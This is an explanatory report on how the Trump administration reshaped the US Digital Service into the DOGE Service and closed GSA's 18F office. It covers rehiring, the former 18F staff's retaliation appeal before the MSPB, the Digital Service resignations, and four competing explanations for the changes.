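Many of the cost-cutters had moved to other government jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) carries a Washington Post analysis that found nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted still in government in July 2026, including the Pentagon's chief data officer. The number could be higher, since DOGE never published its membership. Others joined the National Design Studio, a separate White House team of about 100 people that redesigns government websites. Its head,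 the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, came from DOGE. The studio's work overlaps with what the Digital Service used to do, but its role is narrower.

### Rehiring and the Tech Force

By the summer of 2025 the DOGE Service was trying to fill 40 positions, the same number Green gave for the February dismissals. Its recruitment posts offered two-year terms, as the Digital Service's had. Ausley said the service was mostly looking for mid-career people with management experience.

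OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 with nearly 30 private companies, aiming to place 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in agencies for two years. The DOGE Service helps interview the candidates. More than 25,000 people had expressed interest by 23 December. Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that about 500 engineers had started work by mid-November 2026.

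That is half the target after eleven months. The administration pushed about 20,000 technology workers out of government in 2025, according to Government Executive's *DOGE is about making government services easier to access, its head says* (2026), so the Tech Force has so far brought in one person for every 40 who left. Most of the 20,000 never worked for 18F or the Digital Service, and agencies have also hired through other routes. Still, a program for beginners is a poor substitute for the experienced specialists both teams used to recruit.

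### AI staff and projects

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI specialists at either team, so it is unclear whether the 2025 changes increased or reduced their AI capacity. The GSA as a whole expanded its use of AI that year. Its Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had introduced Google's Gemini and GSAi, an assistant that drafts emails and writes code, but did not connect either tool with 18F. Over the same year, the office that runs the GSA's computer systems lost 40 percent of its staff, and the inspector general warned that the new tools could create security weaknesses. At the DOGE Service, Gleason has urged federal leaders to use AI every day. Her example in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOGE Service Eyes Faster Procurement, AI to Modernize Government* (2026) came from CMS, where she also works. The agency used AI to sort more than 30,000 public comments into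 searchable themes.

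## What the people involved say about the reasons

The administration has never fully explained in public why it took over the US Digital Service and closed 18F. Former 18F employees have given the most detailed account of its motives, alleging that the GSA closed their office as political retaliation.

### The 18F employees' appeal

On 28 May 2025 five former employees, including 18F's last executive director, Lindsay Young, challenged the layoffs before the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Their *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) seeks reinstatement and back pay for them and about 80 colleagues. Its claims are allegations by people who want their jobs back, and the GSA's formal answer does not appear to be public.

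The 18F employees who lost their jobs allege that the government punished 18F for the left-wing politics it attributed to the staff, for their support of diversity programs, and for their resistance to DOGE's demands for access to computer systems. On 26 January the GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, shut down the Diversity Guild, an employee group, along with its chat channel, and 18F staff objected openly. Earlier managers had let the guild's leaders spend half their paid time on it, which made it partly official work, so the administration can argue that ending it was a policy choice. To prove retaliation, the employees would have to show that they lost their jobs for defending the guild.

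The dispute over access began on 10 February, when Thomas Shedd, the director of TTS, asked for full administrative control of its systems, including some that 18F ran. Staff objected that neither he nor the DOGE personnel seeking the same access had gone through the required vetting or shown that they needed it. A security officer ordered TTS staff to comply anyway. The dispute was still going on a week before the layoff notices.

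This is probably the strongest of the retaliation claims, because federal law protects employees who report suspected violations of law. The claim may not cover everyone, since the former staff concede that "many but not all" of them made such reports. They argue that the law also protects people whom managers perceive as whistleblowers or associate with whistleblowers, and they cite earlier MSPB decisions that accepted this.

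The appeal also accuses the GSA of breaking the layoff rules. The GSA defined the competitive area as 18F alone, so 18F's staff couldn't compete for jobs elsewhere in the agency. Staff asked at least three times in early March for the paperwork, including the ranking of employees. On 23 April the GSA's layoff team told them in an unsigned email that the layoffs fell under "liquidation provisions", with "no consideration given to retention standing". Those provisions apply when an agency abolishes every position in a competitive area within 180 days. They are a fairly good answer to the complaint about ranking, provided that 18F was a lawful competitive area, but they don't explain why the GSA abolished the office.

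The former staff say their notices gave no reason except that their positions were being abolished. In a 1980 case, the MSPB held that an agency must show a legitimate management reason for a layoff, and that it would not accept a reorganization that "has no substance" and is a pretext for removing people. In 1984 the board rejected an agency's claim that it had too little work, because the agency was creating positions in the same division. The former staff compare this with the jobs the GSA advertised about 30 days after their notices. The comparison is imperfect, because the GSA called 18F "non-critical" but did not claim to be short of work.

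They also argue that Musk, DOGE and White House officials ordered the layoffs, although the rules leave such decisions to each agency. They relied partly on a May 2025 ruling by a federal judge in California that the workforce order of 11 February probably exceeded the president's powers. In July the Supreme Court suspended that judge's injunction and indicated that the government would probably succeed in arguing that the order was lawful, but it did not rule on any agency's layoff plan. The Supreme Court's decision weakens this part of the appeal but does not affect the retaliation claims.

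No ruling on the appeal appears to be public. The former staff's latest statement, 18F (2026), dated 1 March, describes the case as still pending before the MSPB. A new rule moves layoff appeals to OPM, which answers to the president. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule applies only to notices issued from 2 September 2026, so the 18F case stays with the MSPB.

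It is also unclear whether the former staff can proceed as a class. In mid-2026 the MSPB's online list of class appeals did not include theirs, but the list is incomplete. It also lacked two classes of dismissed probationary employees (people still in a trial period) that judges had approved in December 2025, according to the law firm Cohen Milstein's page *Probationary Federal Employees Appeals*.

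An administrative judge hears such a case first, and the losing side can then ask the board to review the decision. If the board lacks a quorum, it can't review the case and the judge's decision stands. The board had only two members in April 2026, and one of them had stepped aside in about 40 percent of these cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026).

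Probationary employees dismissed from the Digital Service have their own class appeal, which Cohen Milstein and other firms filed in early 2025. They argue more narrowly that the government carried out a mass layoff without following the layoff procedure, so they can win without proving a political motive.

### From the Daily Wire article to the layoff notices

Much of the 18F case depends on the order of events. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published *‘Triggered’ No More* on 31 January 2025, a week after the GSA announced Shedd's appointment. The article called the government's "central computer programming office" one of its most "defiantly left-wing units". It described code and handbook pages that staff had deleted under the new leadership, including a bot that scolded employees for using supposedly offensive terms in messages. It also included the names and pictures of employees.

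The article's most serious accusation was that TTS and 18F had put a million Americans at risk by falsifying information about a security feature. It cited a government audit, evidently the one on Login.gov, a service 18F no longer ran.

Musk reposted the story early on 1 February with the word "Deleted". The repost concerned staff "surrendering" and deleting code, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Musk takes aim at GSA tech shop* (2025), so he may have meant the code. The former staff say he then wrote "The nightmare is over" and repeated that 18F was deleted. He clearly meant the office on 3 February, when he replied "that group has been deleted" to a user who had called 18F a "far left" office that helped build Direct File. 18F's account on X had disappeared by then.

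Trump signed the workforce order on 11 February, and the GSA sent the layoff notices on 28 February. According to 18F's appeal, Musk posted "Deleted" again on 2 March in response to his earlier repost.

Musk had singled out 18F more than a week before Trump signed the order that Shedd later cited for closing it, so the idea of closing 18F probably did not originate in a review under that order. Musk may not have made the decision himself, however. He could have been announcing someone else's plan, or boasting about something he hoped would happen. GSA leaders also had their own reason to make cuts, since they had told managers in early February to halve spending. In late January, Shedd had told staff that the administration saw TTS as "a key source of technical talent", so he either had no plan to close 18F at that point or kept it to himself.

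Trump announced in November 2024 that Musk would lead DOGE, but by 18 February 2025 the White House was denying that he led it or even worked for it, as Botros (2025) reports in *Elon Musk isn't in charge of DOGE or even an employee*. If the denial was accurate, Musk had no formal power to close a GSA office, and someone else had to act on his wishes. The former staff cite a federal appeals judge who wrote in March 2025 that Musk had exercised "operational control" over the foreign aid agency USAID and other agencies. The judge was writing only for himself, and his opinion did not mention 18F.

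Shedd's reference to "the top levels of leadership" barely narrows down who made the decision. Internal GSA messages from February 2025 could probably show who did.

### The Digital Service resignations

The 21 Digital Service employees who quit on 25 February gave their reasons in a joint letter, which the Associated Press obtained. They wrote that they had sworn to serve the public under any administration and could no longer keep that commitment. They refused to use their skills to compromise government systems, put sensitive data at risk or dismantle public services, and they did not want to legitimize DOGE.

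The letter also said that some of the interviewers after the inauguration would not identify themselves, and that they asked about political loyalty. 18F staff said that in their own meetings on 29 January, most of the interviewers withheld their full names and some invitations came from private email addresses. The two groups worked in different parts of government, so the similarity makes both accounts more credible, though the 18F account does not mention loyalty questions.

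The White House did not address these complaints in detail. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, responded that protests and lawsuits would not deter Trump. Musk called the group Democratic holdovers who had refused to return to the office, and said they would have lost their jobs anyway. According to Moynihan's *Requiem for 18F*, Katie Miller, a DOGE spokesperson, disparaged departing staff for hanging "trans flags" at work. Refusing to work in an office would be an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, but party and flags have nothing to do with performance, so the remarks about them support the claim that politics mattered.

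The people who now run the DOGE Service emphasize continuity. Amy Gleason, the acting administrator, says its mission has largely continued, and she knew the old team from working at the Digital Service during Trump's first term. Chase Ausley, the director who described the service's growth in April 2026, was trying to recruit people and so had reason to be positive. Both accounts are useful evidence about the permanent team's current work, but neither explains why the administration dismissed so many of the original staff.

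Some veterans of government technology initially saw promise in DOGE. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the Digital Service as an Obama White House official, argued in late 2024 that government badly needed to cut procedure and that Musk's eagerness to fight might help, though she expected formidable legal obstacles.

18F's alumni were harsher about the result. Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, published several of their accounts soon after the closure. Waldo Jaquith, who worked at 18F from 2016 to 2020 and later held senior posts at the GSA and the Treasury, argued that 18F was "too effective" for Republicans who wanted to show that government fails. Young made much the same claim. Neither took part in the decision, so they are making informed guesses about motive. Their accounts of the work are firmer evidence, although Jaquith does not document his most striking example, a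 three-day project by four people that he says saved the Defense Department $500 million.

### Four explanations compared

If the aim was efficiency, the administration should have judged both teams by their costs and results and kept whichever staff saved money. 18F had a plausible case that it did. Its former employees say they billed agencies $250 an hour in February 2025, demand exceeded their capacity, and the work "mostly paid for itself". They told Nextgov/FCW, in *Fired GSA 18F employees appeal to have jobs reinstated*, that the closure interrupted funded projects on federal permitting and tax filing, which were the kind of modernization DOGE claimed to want.

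"Mostly" implies a loss, and Shedd put the shortfall for fiscal 2024 at about $18 million. If 90 employees each billed half of a 2,080-hour working year at $250 an hour, they would bring in about $23 million. An $18 million gap would mean that 18F billed far less than its old pricing model assumed, that its overhead was very high, or that the figure included other costs. The fees were public money too, so defenders of the closure can argue that even a team that broke even cost taxpayers something. But closing 18F saves money only if its clients drop the work or get it done more cheaply elsewhere.

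Efficiency explains the Digital Service's treatment even less well. The administration dismissed many of the service's experienced engineers, then within months advertised for replacements. 18F's former staff say the government's later recruitment drive proves that efficiency was never the reason. The drive could also mean that officials cut too deeply and corrected the mistake, or that they wanted different people.

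An official did give the **rule against non-essential consulting** as a reason. It could explain the end of 18F, which charged agencies for advice and which Jaquith himself describes as "consultants internal to government". A manager told to cut consulting could sincerely have included 18F. But the GSA wrote the rule for contracts with outside firms, and former staff say the layoff notices did not mention it. The rule did not bind the Digital Service, which was outside the GSA. The broader objection to consulting would have applied there too, since the Digital Service also sent specialists to help agencies temporarily, yet the White House kept that model and later recruited for it.

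If **political hostility** was the reason, both teams would be expected to run into trouble, because they had similar staff and a similar workplace culture. Musk's posts, Miller's remark, the reported loyalty questions and the Digital Service's loss of most of its original staff are all consistent with this explanation. In Mehri & Skalet's *Fired Federal Tech Workers File Appeal with Merit Board* (2025), Richard Condit, the 18F employees' lawyer, also cites the White House budget director's remark about federal workers, "We want to put them in trauma". The remark is evidence of hostility to the civil service in general, but it doesn't explain why 18F was the first TTS program to close.

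Some facts count against the view that the layoffs were meant to punish 18F. The GSA reassigned 16 people from 18F before the layoffs, which is odd if it wanted to punish everyone there. The former staff say 11 of the 16 were white men and call the selection discriminatory, but they don't give the makeup of the whole team, so the number proves little. The Daily Wire's most serious charge was actually about Login.gov, which was on Shedd's list of programs to keep. The administration also pushed out thousands of technology workers whom no article had attacked. Hostility may only have led the administration to cut 18F sooner than it otherwise would have.

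The last explanation is that **a White House unit with access to agencies was useful**. It predicts that the administration would keep the Digital Service's position and add to its powers, whatever happened to its staff. The order of 20 January fits this closely. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had illegally shared millions of employees' records with DOGE, and found no credible explanation of why modernizing OPM required personal information, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The ruling supports the view that DOGE wanted access for more than software work, but it concerns DOGE's conduct at one agency, not the reasons for the renaming.

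In the public-records case, the government replied that the DOGE Service is only an "Executive Office advisory body", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Doge Service v. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia*. But even an advisory body can make good use of access to agencies' systems.

The usefulness explanation predicts only that nobody would fight to save 18F. 18F worked at the invitation of its clients, and Shedd, as director of TTS, could demand access to its systems without keeping the team. Usefulness therefore explains why the Digital Service survived as a unit, while hostility helps explain why so few of its staff remained and why 18F was cut before other GSA programs. Together, the two explanations fit the facts better than efficiency or the consulting rule, but this is inferred from the pattern of events. No public document shows an official comparing the two teams or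 choosing between them.
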